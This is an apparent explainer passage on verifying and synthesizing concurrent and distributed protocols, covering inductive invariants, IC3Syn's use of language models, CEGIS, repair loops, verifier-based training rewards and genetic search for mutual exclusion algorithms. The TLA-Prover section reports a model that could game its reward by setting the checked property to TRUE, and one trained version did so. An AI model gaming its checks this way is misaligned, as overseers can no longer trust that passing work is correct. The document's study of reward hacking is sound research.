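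By contrast, it is easy to produce a consistent history by performing the operations one at a time and recording the results. In this case, generation is easier than checking, even though both tasks are decidable.

### What a certificate adds

A history is easy to check if it also records which write produced the value each read returned, and the order in which the writes to each location took effect. Every constraint on the order of operations is then known, so the checker only has to test whether the constraints form a cycle, which takes time roughly proportional to the length of the history. The system had this information when it ran, but the original history omitted it.

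A commenter on Wentworth's post gave an example with the same structure. It is easy to make a semiprime, a number with exactly two prime factors, by multiplying two large primes. Recognizing a semiprime without being given its factors seems to require factoring it, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. But if the generator also supplies the two primes, the checker only has to multiply them and test that each is prime, which is fast. The primes are a certificate, meaning extra information that makes a true claim easy to check.

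Other commenters thought the halting example went wrong here. In complexity theory, verifying means checking a proof that comes with the answer, and whoever writes the halting program in Wentworth's example supplies none. Vanessa Kosoy added that, with a suitable notion of proof, checking is never harder than generating. If a procedure can find a proof for every instance that has one, a checker can ignore the proof it is given and run that procedure itself. Her argument is correct, but it applies to a generator that must settle instances chosen by someone else, whereas Wentworth's generator chooses its own instance and need not know how to prove anything. A protocol designer is usually somewhere in between, with a rough idea of why the design works that isn't recorded in the code.

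For safety properties, the standard certificate is an inductive invariant. This is a condition *I* on single states that satisfies three formulas, where Init describes the starting states, Next the permitted steps from a state *s* to a state *s′*, and Safe the safety property:

$$\text{Init}(s) \Rightarrow I(s)$$
$$I(s) \land \text{Next}(s, s') \Rightarrow I(s')$$
$$I(s) \Rightarrow \text{Safe}(s)$$

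The first formula guarantees that *I* is true at the start, and the second that no step can make it false. *I* is therefore true in every reachable state, and the third formula guarantees that the safety property is too. Each formula covers at most one step of a run. The checker never explores the state graph, so the graph can in principle be infinite.

### A lock for any number of processes

The ticket lock is a simpler relative of the Bakery algorithm. It has two shared counters, *next* and *serving*, which both start at 0. Each process is idle, waiting or inside the critical section, and all of them start idle. There are three kinds of step:

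- **Draw.** An idle process takes the value of *next* as its ticket, adds 1 to *next*, and starts waiting. All this happens in one indivisible step.
- **Enter.** A waiting process whose ticket equals *serving* goes inside.
- **Leave.** A process inside discards its ticket, adds 1 to *serving*, and becomes idle.

The safety property is that at most one process is inside. It is not inductive by itself. Take a state in which *serving* is 5, process 1 is inside with ticket 5, and process 2 is waiting, also with ticket 5. Only one process is inside, so the state is safe, but process 2 can now enter and break the rule. The lock can never actually reach this state, because two processes cannot draw the same ticket. The safety property doesn't contain that fact, so the invariant has to supply it. Two clauses are enough:

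1. The tickets in processes' hands are exactly the numbers from *serving* up to *next* − 1, and no two processes hold the same one.
2. Any process inside holds the ticket equal to *serving*.

At the start both counters are 0 and no process holds a ticket or is inside, so both clauses are true. Draw gives a process the number *next* as its ticket and then raises *next* by 1, which extends the range by exactly the new ticket. Enter changes no tickets, and the process that goes inside holds the ticket equal to *serving*.

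Leave takes slightly more thought. By clause 2, the departing process holds the ticket *serving*, the lowest in the range, so clause 1 stays true when the process discards that ticket and raises *serving* by 1. No other process can be inside, because it would also hold the ticket *serving*, contrary to clause 1. Clause 2 is therefore true after the departure, since it applies only to processes that are inside and there are none.

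Finally, two processes inside at the same time would both hold the ticket *serving*, which clause 1 rules out, so mutual exclusion holds. The proof covers infinitely many states and is the same length for any number of processes.

A similar certificate works for liveness. A waiting process with ticket *t* has *t* − *serving* processes ahead of it, and this number falls by 1 at every Leave. By clause 1, somebody always holds the ticket *serving* while anyone is waiting, and that process can either enter or leave. Its step stays possible until it takes it, so weak fairness is enough to guarantee that the count reaches zero and the waiting process gets in. (Weak fairness includes the assumption here that nobody stays inside forever.)

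### The proof also needs checking

Software can automatically check whether the three formulas hold for a proposed invariant if the instance is finite. With an arbitrary number of processes, the check covers infinitely many states, and no algorithm can decide every such case. Some tools therefore restrict the language for describing the protocol and its invariant so that the question becomes decidable. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models*, object that these restrictions exclude common ways of writing TLA+ and can distort a protocol's natural structure. The alternative is to write a proof that the formulas hold, which the TLA+ Proof System (TLAPS) checks step by step. The complete certificate then consists of the invariant and the proof.

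A safe protocol always has an inductive invariant, because "this state is reachable" satisfies all three formulas. But the protocol may have no usable invariant. *Inadequacy of Computable Loop Invariants* constructs a program with one loop and three variables, using only adding one, doubling and halving. The program never terminates when the variables start at zero, but the invariants that prove this are all undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can tell in which states they are true. The example is artificial, but it shows that requiring a certificate can exclude some correct programs.

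### Finding the invariant

Certificates make checking mechanical again, but the generator then has to produce both the protocol and the reason it works. Cao and colleagues report that finding an invariant often takes experts weeks or months.

How much harder it is to find an assertion about a program than to check one depends partly on how many candidates there are. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato prove that finding sound assertions and checking them are equivalent problems if the assertions come from a finite set, because a finder can pass each assertion in the set to the checker. This equivalence only concerns whether an algorithm exists, and a finite set can still be far too large to search.

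The Bakery algorithm gives an idea of how much computation finding an invariant can take. Goel and colleagues applied IC3PO, which searches for invariants in small instances and generalizes them to all sizes, to a version in which a read that overlaps a write can return any value. IC3PO started with three processes and three ticket numbers and found its final invariant at four processes. The search took 23 minutes and 87,707 calls to a SAT solver. It eliminated 3,358 states like the one with two tickets numbered 5, which satisfy the conditions found so far but can lead in one step to a state that violates them. TLAPS confirmed that the resulting invariant, which has 42 clauses besides the safety property, is inductive.

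Lamport had already written an invariant for this version by hand, and IC3PO's is very similar. Where they differ, IC3PO's is weaker and sometimes clumsier. For example, each process raises a flag while choosing a ticket, and it is easy to see from the code that the flag is always down later on. Lamport's invariant includes this fact, but IC3PO instead found a more complicated set of conditions that would have to be true if the flag were still up.

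### Letting a language model guess the clauses

Cao and colleagues' system, IC3Syn, divides the search between a language model and the IC3 procedure, which IC3PO also builds on. IC3 maintains a series of conditions called frames. The first describes the starting states. Each later frame *k* is true of every state the protocol can reach within *k* steps, but may also be true of many unreachable states. At first the later frames contain only the safety property, and the procedure tightens them as follows.

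1. Look for a state in the last frame from which one step violates safety.
2. If there is one, look for a state in the frame before it that leads to it, and continue backward. If the trail reaches a starting state, the protocol really is unsafe.
3. If the trail runs out earlier, add a clause to the frames that excludes the state where it ended.
4. When no bad states remain in the last frame, start a new one and copy forward every clause that one step cannot break.
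5. Stop when two neighboring frames are identical. Every step from the first leads into the second, which is the same condition, so that condition is an inductive invariant.

The third step requires a guess. A clause can always exclude just the one bad state, but that makes hardly any progress. If the bad state in the ticket lock has two tickets numbered 5, a useful clause would exclude every state in which two processes share a ticket. Standard IC3 generalizes by dropping details from a list of true-or-false values, which doesn't suit TLA+ states made of sets and functions. IC3Syn instead prompts the language model with the protocol and the current bad states to generate 10 to 15 clauses.

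TLC then discards any proposed clause that is false in some reachable state of a small instance, and the next prompt includes the state that disproved it. IC3Syn adds a clause to a frame only if Apalache, a model checker that passes formulas to a solver instead of listing states, confirms that the clause is true at the start and after every step from the previous frame. If the language model never proposes a usable clause, IC3Syn excludes one by one the bad states it has collected, so on a finite instance it still finishes in principle.

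Cao and colleagues compared this with asking the model for a whole invariant at once. Their example is two-phase commit, in which several nodes vote on a transaction and may commit it only if all vote yes. Claude Opus 4.6 made 44 attempts and ran out of time. Each attempt had 13 to 26 clauses, many of them correct, but the model often added that an abort signal implies that some node has not voted yes. This is false, since a node can vote yes and then crash. The counterexample showed only that the conjunction had failed, and the model kept switching between variants without finding the faulty clause. IC3Syn, which tests clauses separately, found an invariant in 171 seconds with two calls to the same model.

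The full test covered 29 protocols. Each tool had a limit of ten minutes on most of them and two hours on the two hardest.

| Method | Protocols solved |
|---|---|
| IC3Syn with Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 29 |
| IC3Syn with Gemini 3 Flash, a weaker model | 27 of 29 |
| IC3PO | 26 of 29 |
| Endive, which needs building blocks chosen by an expert | 24 of 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone, retrying after each failure | 23 of 29 |
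| SWISS, which enumerates candidates from templates | 17 of 29 |

The model alone did better than the two-phase commit example suggests. It was faster than IC3Syn on 19 of the 23 protocols it solved, often finishing in about ten seconds. Some of these protocols are very simple, and most come from Endive's published collection, so the model may have seen some of their invariants in training. The model needed IC3 to solve the six others, which include most of the hardest. With IC3, even Gemini 3 Flash solved four of them. Newer models may need less help from IC3, but their output would still need to be checked.

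The hardest case was a protocol that MongoDB uses to elect a leader while the set of servers is changing. None of the four older tools in the study solved it, and IC3Syn took 75 minutes, much of it spent waiting for Apalache. The invariant had 15 clauses besides the safety property, and eight of them turned out to be redundant. One of the difficult clauses requires that, for any two servers *s* and *t*, every quorum of *s* (a group large enough to elect a leader) contains a server that has either reached *t*'s election term or adopted a newer configuration than *s*. Such a rule is hard to guess from bad states that each show only a few particular servers.

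All earlier checks covered only small instances. Cao and colleagues then proved in TLAPS that all 29 invariants are inductive for any number of processes. Language-model agents wrote most of these proofs. The MongoDB proof runs to more than 3,000 lines, none of which a person wrote directly. Nobody has to trust the agents, because TLAPS rejects any step it cannot verify. The theorems establish safety for the protocols as written in TLA+. They don't cover liveness or the database code that implements the MongoDB protocol.

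## How a checker's verdict guides the next attempt

IC3Syn could use a language model that often guessed wrong, because checkers rejected the wrong guesses. A similar loop can produce whole protocols. A generator proposes a candidate and a checker examines it. The verdict can then be used to filter candidates, guide repairs or reward the generator in training. Filtering discards rejected candidates but doesn't change the generator's success rate. Repair is meant to raise that rate on the current problem, and training is meant to raise it on every later problem.

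### Filtering independent attempts

Suppose each attempt is correct with the same probability *p*, whatever happened in earlier attempts. The chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Let *N* be the average number of attempts needed. The first attempt always happens, and with probability 1 − *p* it fails and puts the generator back at the start. So *N* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*N*, which gives *N* = 1/*p*. If generating a candidate costs *g* and checking it costs *v*, the expected cost of a correct protocol is

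$$\frac{g+v}{p}$$

A generator with *p* = 0.05 is nearly useless alone, since 19 of every 20 answers are wrong. With a checker, it needs 20 attempts on average to produce a correct answer. However, 20 attempts succeed only 64 percent of the time, and a 95 percent chance of success requires 59 attempts.

The cost formula also shows when a weak generator is good enough. Suppose a weak model costs 1 cent per candidate and is right 5 percent of the time, while a strong one costs 20 cents and is right half the time. If checking is free, a correct protocol costs 20 cents on average with the weak model and 40 cents with the strong one. But the weak model needs ten times as many checks, so the strong model becomes cheaper once a check costs more than about 1.1 cents.

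These formulas apply only if checks are feasible, which state explosion can prevent, and if the checker never accepts an incorrect candidate. If it sometimes does, each extra attempt is another chance to accept a flawed protocol.

The assumption that attempts are independent and have equal chances of success often fails too. If a model always solves one problem in 20 and never solves the others, its average success rate is 5 percent, and retrying will not raise it. In *TLA-Prover*, Spencer, Bisharat and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 20 billion parameters to write TLA+ specifications. It solved 9 of 30 test problems with one attempt each, and 11 with eight attempts each. If every attempt had an independent 30 percent chance of success, eight attempts per problem would solve about 28.

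Researchers can avoid assuming that all problems are equally hard by measuring each problem separately. They generate *n* answers, count the number *c* that are correct, and calculate

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

This formula, which Adnan and Kuhn (2025) discuss in *The Debugging Decay Index*, gives the share of possible groups of *k* answers that contain at least one correct answer. If one of ten answers is correct, half of all groups of five contain it. Averaging this share over problems gives the expected success rate for *k* attempts.

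### Counterexample-guided synthesis

Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) uses the checker's counterexample to rule out other candidates that would fail in the same way, while filtering does not use it. CEGIS needs a set of candidates, a checker, and a learner that chooses among the candidates.

1. The learner picks a candidate that no counterexample has ruled out. If none is left, the set contains no correct candidate and the loop stops.
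2. The checker tests the candidate against the full specification. If it passes, the loop stops with a solution.
3. If it fails, the checker returns a counterexample.
4. The learner rules out every candidate that the counterexample refutes, and returns to step 1.

If the set of candidates is finite and every check finishes, the loop must terminate, because each round rules out at least the candidate that just failed. Jha and Seshia (2014) explain in *Are There Good Mistakes?* that the loop may never terminate if the set is infinite. Suppose a protocol must never drop a message, and messages can arrive in bursts of any length. The candidates are buffers of every fixed size, plus one buffer that grows as needed. A learner that always tries the smallest remaining buffer will propose one slot, then two, then three, and the checker will refute each with a slightly longer burst. The learner never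 reaches the growing buffer, the only correct candidate.

Jha and Seshia prove that minimal counterexamples do not enlarge the class of problems that CEGIS can solve. Their theorem does not cover speed, so the shortest counterexamples, like those TLC finds, may still help CEGIS succeed faster.

### Three locks and 36 candidates

Let two processes, P and Q, each take three locks, A, B and C, and hold them all until done. Each process can take the locks in six orders, so there are 36 candidates. Whether a candidate is safe depends only on which lock each process takes first.

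| | Q starts with A | Q starts with B | Q starts with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **P starts with A** | 4 safe | 4 can deadlock | 4 can deadlock |
| **P starts with B** | 4 can deadlock | 4 safe | 4 can deadlock |
| **P starts with C** | 4 can deadlock | 4 can deadlock | 4 safe |

The 12 candidates in which both processes take the same lock first are safe because, as in the repaired two-lock protocol, the process that has to wait holds no lock. The other 24 can deadlock as the faulty protocol did, because each process can take its first lock and later need the one the other holds.

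Suppose the learner proposes the order A, B, C for P and B, C, A for Q. The checker finds a deadlock in three steps: P takes A, Q takes B, and Q takes C. P now waits for B and Q waits for A. Taken literally, this trace refutes only the candidate that produced it, because with any other pair of orders, some process would take or wait for a different lock. Ruling out bad candidates one at a time could take 24 rejections.

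But the first two steps, in which P takes A and Q takes B, make deadlock unavoidable. A counterexample cut down to those two steps rules out all four candidates that start this way. There are six ways for the processes to start with different locks, so six such counterexamples rule out all 24 bad candidates, and the learner will find a safe one by its seventh attempt. Generalizing further, to a rule that P must never start with A, would also exclude four safe candidates.

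With two processes, this saves little. A third of the candidates are safe, so filtering takes three attempts on average, compared with 2.5 for a CEGIS learner that picks at random from the remaining candidates. With ten processes, all ten must start with the same lock, so only one candidate in 3⁹ = 19,683 is safe, and filtering would take 19,683 attempts on average. CEGIS needs at most 270 counterexamples, because there are 45 pairs of processes and six ways for each pair to start with different locks.

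The learner also has to find a candidate that satisfies all the constraints collected so far, which can be slow. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) proves that synthesis over finite domains is NP-hard for a large class of such methods. The learner is often a SAT solver or a similar symbolic program. Solar-Lezama, Jones and Bodík extended CEGIS to concurrent programs in *Sketching Concurrent Data Structures*, and *Efficient Synthesis of Symbolic Distributed Protocols by Sketching* (2024) applies it to TLA+ protocols with some expressions left blank.

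### When a language model makes the repair

A language model can act as the learner, as in *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (2026), where counterexamples reduced the number of candidates the model had to generate. But a trace shows how a protocol fails, not which line to change. If P starts with lock A and Q with lock B, changing either process could fix the deadlock. P has five other possible orders, and only the two that start with B remove the deadlock. If the model changes both processes at once, so that P starts with B and Q with A, the deadlock returns with the locks swapped, and repeating the change restores the original mistake.

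*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) uses a verifier's verdict to guide a model's next attempt at an access-control policy, which specifies who may do what with which data. The verifier checks that the policy permits every required request and no forbidden ones. A bare rejection doesn't show which requirement failed, so the model may loosen a policy that is already too loose. AutoCedar's feedback therefore includes whether to tighten or loosen the policy and, where possible, a request that the policy handles wrongly.

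In a test on 100 tasks, GPT-5.5 at low reasoning effort passed 84 with one attempt and full knowledge of the target. It passed 94 when it could revise its policy using the verifier's raw output, and all 100 with AutoCedar's directions. The rise from 84 to 94 may come partly from having more attempts, since the test had no group that made fresh attempts without feedback. The rise from 94 to 100 is better evidence that the directions help, because both repair loops averaged just over two rounds.

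A deadlock report does not clearly indicate whether the next attempt should allow more runs or fewer. Releasing a lock earlier can remove a deadlock by allowing more runs, while acquiring locks in a common order removes it by allowing fewer.

Language models also undermine the argument that CEGIS must terminate. A symbolic learner cannot propose a candidate it has ruled out, but a language model can, even with the counterexample in its prompt. Vatsa and colleagues point out that the model keeps no exact record of the remaining candidates. The surrounding program can store every counterexample and quickly reject repeated mistakes, but it cannot make the model propose a new candidate.

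How often models undo their own earlier fixes seems to depend on the task. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026) examines models repairing configuration code for computing infrastructure. Some security checks, especially those on access permissions, alternated between passing and failing, apparently because the model kept switching between versions that passed different checks. In *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026), all 15 runs converged within three rounds without setbacks. *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* (2026) reports no oscillation in 19 programs that needed two to nine rounds.

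The last two studies involved easier repairs. Seventeen of the 19 programs had only syntax errors, and the 15 runs mostly needed a missing annotation added or a few proof obligations fixed. Adding an annotation rarely breaks anything else, whereas changing one process's lock order affects every process that shares those locks.

Feedback is worth using only if it helps a model solve more problems than it would by spending the same effort on fresh attempts. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, on 77 classical algorithms with machine-checked proofs. For the same number of generations, repair did no better than independent sampling and was often worse. Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger model, nearly tripled its pass rate over 15 rounds of repair in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The paper did not compare this with independent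 sampling for the same number of generations, so some of the gain may come from making more attempts. The model that Spencer and colleagues trained solved no additional problems after three rounds of TLC error messages.

### Whether repair loops converge

In *The 4/δ Bound*, Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025) present a theorem about loops that combine a language model with a verifier. The loop has four stages: generating code, compiling it, finding invariants, and proving the result with a solver. Each attempt completes the current stage with probability δ, and a failed attempt repeats that stage. By the same argument as for filtering, each stage takes 1/δ attempts on average, so the whole process takes 4/δ, or eight when δ = 0.5. For any δ above zero, the loop eventually succeeds with probability 1.

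The mathematics is simple, but the assumptions are strong. The success rate must be the same at every stage and stay constant, earlier failures must not affect later attempts, and a completed stage must stay completed. Dantas and colleagues report that 90,000 trials closely matched the theorem, but these trials were random numbers drawn from the distribution that the theorem assumes, generated in about a tenth of a second. They confirm the arithmetic but provide no evidence about language models. Dantas and colleagues leave tests with real models to future work.

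Other experiments contradict the assumptions. The alternating security checks show that a repair can undo earlier progress. A single δ also does not fit both Dafny and Verus, a verifier for Rust. Zhao and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash quickly got past syntax and type errors in Dafny but kept making them through all 15 rounds in Verus.

The success rate also falls. Adnan and Kuhn measured how effectively 18 mostly older models debugged short programming exercises, and fitted the results with an exponential curve:

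$$E(t)=E_0e^{-\lambda t}$$

Here *t* is the number of debugging attempts and λ is the rate of decline. Most of the models lost 60 to 80 percent of their effectiveness within two or three attempts. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with newer models and several repair tools. The first three or four repairs brought most of the gains, and improvement was close to zero after five to seven.

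A decline like this would remove the guarantee of eventual success. If the chance of success starts at 30 percent and halves with each attempt, the chance of ever succeeding is only about 49 percent, even with unlimited attempts.

The measured decline could occur even if models did not get worse at any particular problem. Suppose half the problems have an 80 percent chance of success at every attempt and the other half have 5 percent. The easy problems tend to be solved first, so the success rate among unsolved problems falls from 42 percent to 18 and then 8, although no individual chance has changed. But Adnan and Kuhn found that clearing the conversation and starting again from the original problem could restore progress. This suggests that the failed attempts in the prompt are part of the cause, and it favors a few rounds of repair followed by a fresh start.

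### Verdicts as a training reward

Filtering and repair leave the model unchanged. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model to make higher-reward answers more likely, and a checker can supply the reward. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to solve it, which he calls the "verifier's law". He lists five conditions that make a task suitable for this kind of training, and model checking meets some better than others.

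| Wei's condition | How well model checking meets it |
|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Well, once people agree on the specification |
| Checking takes seconds | Well for small protocols, badly for large ones |
| Many solutions can be checked at once | Well, since checks are independent, but each needs its own memory |
| The verdict closely tracks quality | Well for the stated properties within the bounds, but not beyond them |
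| Solutions can be ranked from better to worse | Badly, since the verdict is normally yes or no |

Wei also observes that preparation can make a task easier to verify, as an answer key does for a mathematics contest. For protocols, this preparation is writing a formal specification, which a checker can then use to check any number of candidates.

His evidence for the law is that most popular AI benchmarks are easy to verify and have been solved. But he notes that benchmarks that are hard to verify rarely become popular, which weakens this evidence. Other factors clearly matter too. On the same 77 algorithms, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 40 percent in Dafny, 25 percent in Verus and 8 percent in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, although all three give definite verdicts. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difficulty of Verus partly to a shortage of training data.

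The lack of a graded reward causes a specific problem in training. Spencer and colleagues used group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model generates several answers to each problem. Each answer's reward *r* is compared with the group's mean *r̄* and standard deviation σ:

$$A=\frac{r-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

Training makes answers with positive *A* more likely and those with negative *A* less likely. If every answer fails, every reward equals the mean, so *A* is zero (a small constant added to σ prevents division by zero) and the model learns nothing from them. With four answers per problem and *p* = 0.05, all four fail 81 percent of the time. Spencer and colleagues' starting model solved none of the 30 test problems.

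Wei suggests averaging yes-or-no results over many examples to get a continuous reward. The average is a useful overall score for a model, but it cannot show which of four failed protocols came closest to working. Researchers who search for protocols without language models have derived graded scores from model checking itself.

Spencer and colleagues instead divided success into stages. They also gave the model broken specifications to repair, so that it could usually make some improvement. A repair earned 0.1 for making the specification parse, another 0.3 for passing TLC, and another 0.6 if its correctness property was sensitive to small changes. The model solved 4 of the 30 problems after initial training on 1,053 verified examples, and then 9 after 160 steps of repair training.

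The test is small, and the successes were mostly simple specifications that followed one template. The model solved two of three mutual exclusion problems but none of the three communication problems or the three labeled concurrency. It never solved any of the harder kinds of problem during training, so it had no successes on them to learn from. Each TLC run also took 1 to 60 seconds, which limited training to about four answers per step on two graphics processors.

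Proof verifiers often provide a more graded signal. According to *VeruSteer* (2026), Verus reports how many proof obligations it verified and how many errors it found. These counts are only a rough guide to progress, since fixing a syntax error can expose many other errors. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model on staged rewards from Dafny's verifier. The average reward on validation problems was 0.022 before training and 0.539 at the end, so the signal was frequent enough to learn from. But the final reward on training problems was higher, at 0.752, and the validation reward had already started to fall, which suggests overfitting.

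Training also encourages a model to exploit gaps in the check. In *TLA-Prover*, the model writes both the protocol and the property that TLC checks, so it could always pass by setting the property to TRUE. The final 0.6 of the reward is meant to prevent this. It is given only if TLC finds a violation after a program slightly alters the property, for example by changing "the count is between 0 and *N*" to "between 1 and *N*". No such alteration makes TRUE fail. The test caught one such property in a version of the model trained by another method, and none in the final model.

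Spencer and colleagues acknowledge that a property can pass this test and still leave out what matters. In the two-lock protocol, the property "each process is at a position between 0 and 4" is sensitive to changes in its limits, but it would also be true if both processes held the same lock.

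## Searching for protocols without a language model

When a checker filters candidates, the number of candidates it takes to find a correct protocol depends on *p*, the chance that a candidate is correct. A language model's *p* reflects both the difficulty of the task and the number of similar protocols in its training data. Some search methods remove the effect of training data because they start with only a specification and a list of permitted instructions. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on mutual exclusion between two processes.

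### Enumerating every short algorithm

The simplest generator produces every possible candidate. Bar-David and Taubenfeld's *Brief Announcement* (2003) describes a tool that generates every algorithm fitting the parameters a user sets for the problem. Preliminary tests discard some candidates, a verifier checks the rest, and the generator uses the verifier's results to speed up the rest of the search. The tool found hundreds of new mutual exclusion algorithms. But even for short algorithms, it might have to reject hundreds of millions of candidates before finding a correct one.

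The number of possible programs grows quickly with length. With 20 possible instructions for each line, there are 64 million programs of six lines and 25.6 billion of eight. *Searching for Mutual Exclusion Algorithms Using BDDs* (2002), which reports an earlier search of this kind, calls the explosion of the search space the most serious problem. Enumeration is practical for short algorithms only because checking them is so fast. At a millisecond each, 300 million checks take about three and a half days.

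### Why a yes-or-no verdict gives too little guidance

Enumeration treats a nearly correct algorithm the same as a useless one. In *Model Checking-Based Genetic Programming with an Application to Mutual Exclusion*, Katz and Peled (2008) tried to exploit the difference with genetic programming, which improves programs through random changes and selection.

1. Generate 150 random programs.
2. Pick five programs at random and produce 150 new ones from them, mostly by mutation. A mutation can replace part of a program, insert an instruction, wrap an instruction in a loop, or delete something.
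3. Score each new program with a model checker.
4. From these 155 programs, choose five at random, with better odds for higher scores, to replace the five from step 2.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until a program satisfies the whole specification, or give up after 2,000 rounds.

Step 4 needs scores that differ between programs. Almost every random program is incorrect, so a yes-or-no verdict would give nearly all of them the same score, and selection would be nearly random. (GRPO has the same problem when every answer in a group fails.) Counting how many properties a program satisfies is only slightly better. *Synthesizing, correcting and improving code* (2016), a later article by Katz and Peled, calls such a score "quite flat" and says it has very little chance of leading to a solution.

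Katz and Peled therefore graded each property on four levels, based on how many choices a hostile scheduler would need to force a violation.

| Level | What the model checker finds | Hostile choices needed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No run satisfies the property | none | 0 |
| 1 | Some runs satisfy it, but the program can reach a state from which violation is unavoidable | finitely many | 70 |
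| 2 | Violation is always avoidable, but some endless run violates the property | infinitely many | 80 |
| 3 | Every run satisfies the property | no number is enough | 100 |

Suppose each process raises a flag, waits until the other's flag is down, enters the critical section, and lowers its flag when it leaves. If both raise their flags before either looks, both wait forever. A few unlucky steps make this unavoidable, so the property "a process that wants to enter eventually does" is at level 1. If a waiting process instead keeps lowering and raising its flag, the two can still block each other forever, but only if the scheduler keeps timing their steps badly. A better-timed step could always let one of them in, so the property is now at level 2. Both programs are incorrect, but the second is closer to a solution and gets a higher score.

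To find the level, the checker combines the program's states with an automaton for the property, much as in ordinary LTL checking. It divides the resulting graph into strongly connected components, groups of states that can all reach one another. Every endless run eventually stays inside one component. If a component has no way out and no run inside it satisfies the property, a program that enters it must violate the property, so the level is at most 1. If every component without a way out contains a satisfying run, the level is 2 or 3, and an ordinary check for violations decides which. This analysis takes more computation than a plain pass-or-fail check because the automaton must be deterministic, so that each run follows a single path.

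A program earns points for liveness only after it fully satisfies mutual exclusion. Otherwise, a program that never makes a process wait would score well, because every process enters its critical section. Katz and Peled also deducted a tenth of a point for each element of the program, to keep programs short. They also tried grading programs by probabilistic and quantitative model checking, but those searches did not converge.

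One successful run shows how the scores helped. The search had reached a program that scored 94.34. By the scoring rules, that means six of the seven properties held in full, one was at level 2 because a process could starve, and the program lost 2.8 points for length. A mutation then added a line that set a third shared bit when a process left the critical section. Nothing read this bit yet, so the line only lowered the score by half a point, for length. The program survived because selection favors high scores but does not require them. A later mutation made the waiting loop read the new bit, which produced a correct algorithm similar to Dekker's, a classic solution for two processes.

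### Millions of candidates per success

Katz and Peled tested three variants of the problem. The last two columns below give the time per program, which is the duration of a run divided by the number of programs tested, and the number of programs per success, which also accounts for failed runs.

| Variant | Successful runs | Programs tested per run | Time per run | Time per program | Programs per success |
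|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two shared bits, no deadlock | 40% | 156,600 | 128 s | 0.8 ms | 0.4 to 0.6 million |
| Three shared bits, no starvation, simple conditions | 6% | 282,300 | 397 s | 1.4 ms | 4.7 to 5.0 million |
| Three shared bits, no starvation, compound conditions | 7% | 271,950 | 363 s | 1.3 ms | 3.9 to 4.3 million |

The last column gives a range because Katz and Peled do not specify whether their averages include failed runs. If they do, the number of programs per success is the average divided by the success rate, or 282,300 / 0.06 = 4.7 million for the second variant. If they don't, we have to add about 16 failed runs per success, each testing 300,150 programs (the first 150 plus 150 in each of 2,000 rounds), for a total of 5.0 million. The averages probably exclude failed runs. On the first variant, 60 percent of runs failed, and if each had tested 300,150 programs, including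 them would have made the average at least 180,000, which is higher than the reported figure.

Either way, the harder variants required four or five million candidates per success. Generating and checking a candidate took roughly a millisecond, so each success took one and a half to two hours on a 2.6 GHz processor. The generator was still useful at that success rate because the checker was so fast.

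Correct programs may be much rarer than one in five million, since the scores steered the search toward them. Enumeration can require hundreds of millions of rejections, which also suggests this, but the comparison is rough because the two projects searched different sets of programs.

On the third variant, some runs found the algorithm that Gary Peterson published in 1981, 16 years after Dijkstra's first solution. With descriptive names for the shared bits, each process runs this code:

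```
flag[me] = 1
turn = me
while flag[other] == 1 and turn == me: wait
critical section
flag[me] = 0
```

If both processes try to enter, each writes its own number into `turn`, and the second write replaces the first. The process that wrote last waits while the other enters. If only one process tries to enter, it does not wait, because the other's flag is down.

Katz and Peled (2014), in *Synthesis of Parametric Programs using Genetic Programming and Model Checking*, report that the method later found two algorithms arguably simpler than Peterson's, after they allowed slight differences between the two processes. They also used it on α-core, a published protocol that coordinates joint actions among several processes. The search first varied the arrangement of processes until it found one that made the protocol fail, and then varied the protocol until it passed. Whenever a new arrangement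 made a candidate fail, the search added that arrangement to the tests, much as CEGIS adds counterexamples. The repair changed the condition on a single line. Because α-core works with any number of processes, passing these tests is evidence but not proof that the repair is correct.

### Building blocks from a designer

A designer who understands the problem can make the search space much smaller. In *CGCExplorer*, Vechev, Yahav and colleagues (2007) searched for concurrent garbage collectors, which reclaim unused memory while the program runs. These are hard to design because the program can move a pointer into memory that the collector has already scanned, and the collector may then free an object still in use. The researchers supplied small steps, such as marking an object or increasing its reference count, and some constraints on their order. The search determined the rest of the order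 and which steps had to be indivisible.

In one run, Vechev and colleagues covered 1,624,320 algorithms but called the model checker on only 1,833 of them. Those checks settled the rest, because making fewer steps indivisible can only add interleavings. If an algorithm fails, so does every version with fewer indivisible steps, and if it passes, so does every version with more. The run found six correct algorithms, counting only those that need the least indivisibility. They split the run into four parts, and the slowest took nearly 35 hours. Checking took most of the time, and the largest check used 7.8 of the machine's 8 gigabytes of memory.

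An earlier run had covered 364,032 algorithms and found none that worked. Vechev and colleagues studied why the candidates failed and added a flag that tells the main program which phase the collector is in. The six solutions came from the search that included this flag. Exhaustive search, unlike genetic programming, could show that the earlier building blocks and constraints were not enough, but people had to come up with the flag.

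### Protocol design as a game

*Learning Provably Correct Distributed Protocols Without Human Knowledge* (Hui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies methods from game-playing programs to protocols that tolerate crashes. One of its tasks is consensus, in which every process starts with a 0 or a 1 and all must decide on the same value. If they all start with the same value, they must choose it. In each round, every process broadcasts its state, receives the others' states, and moves to a new state. A process that crashes during a broadcast may reach only some of the others.

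The known solution is FloodSet. Every process repeatedly broadcasts all the values it has seen, and after *f* + 1 rounds it decides on the smallest, where *f* is the maximum number of crashes. At least one of these rounds has no crash, and after that round all surviving processes have seen the same values.

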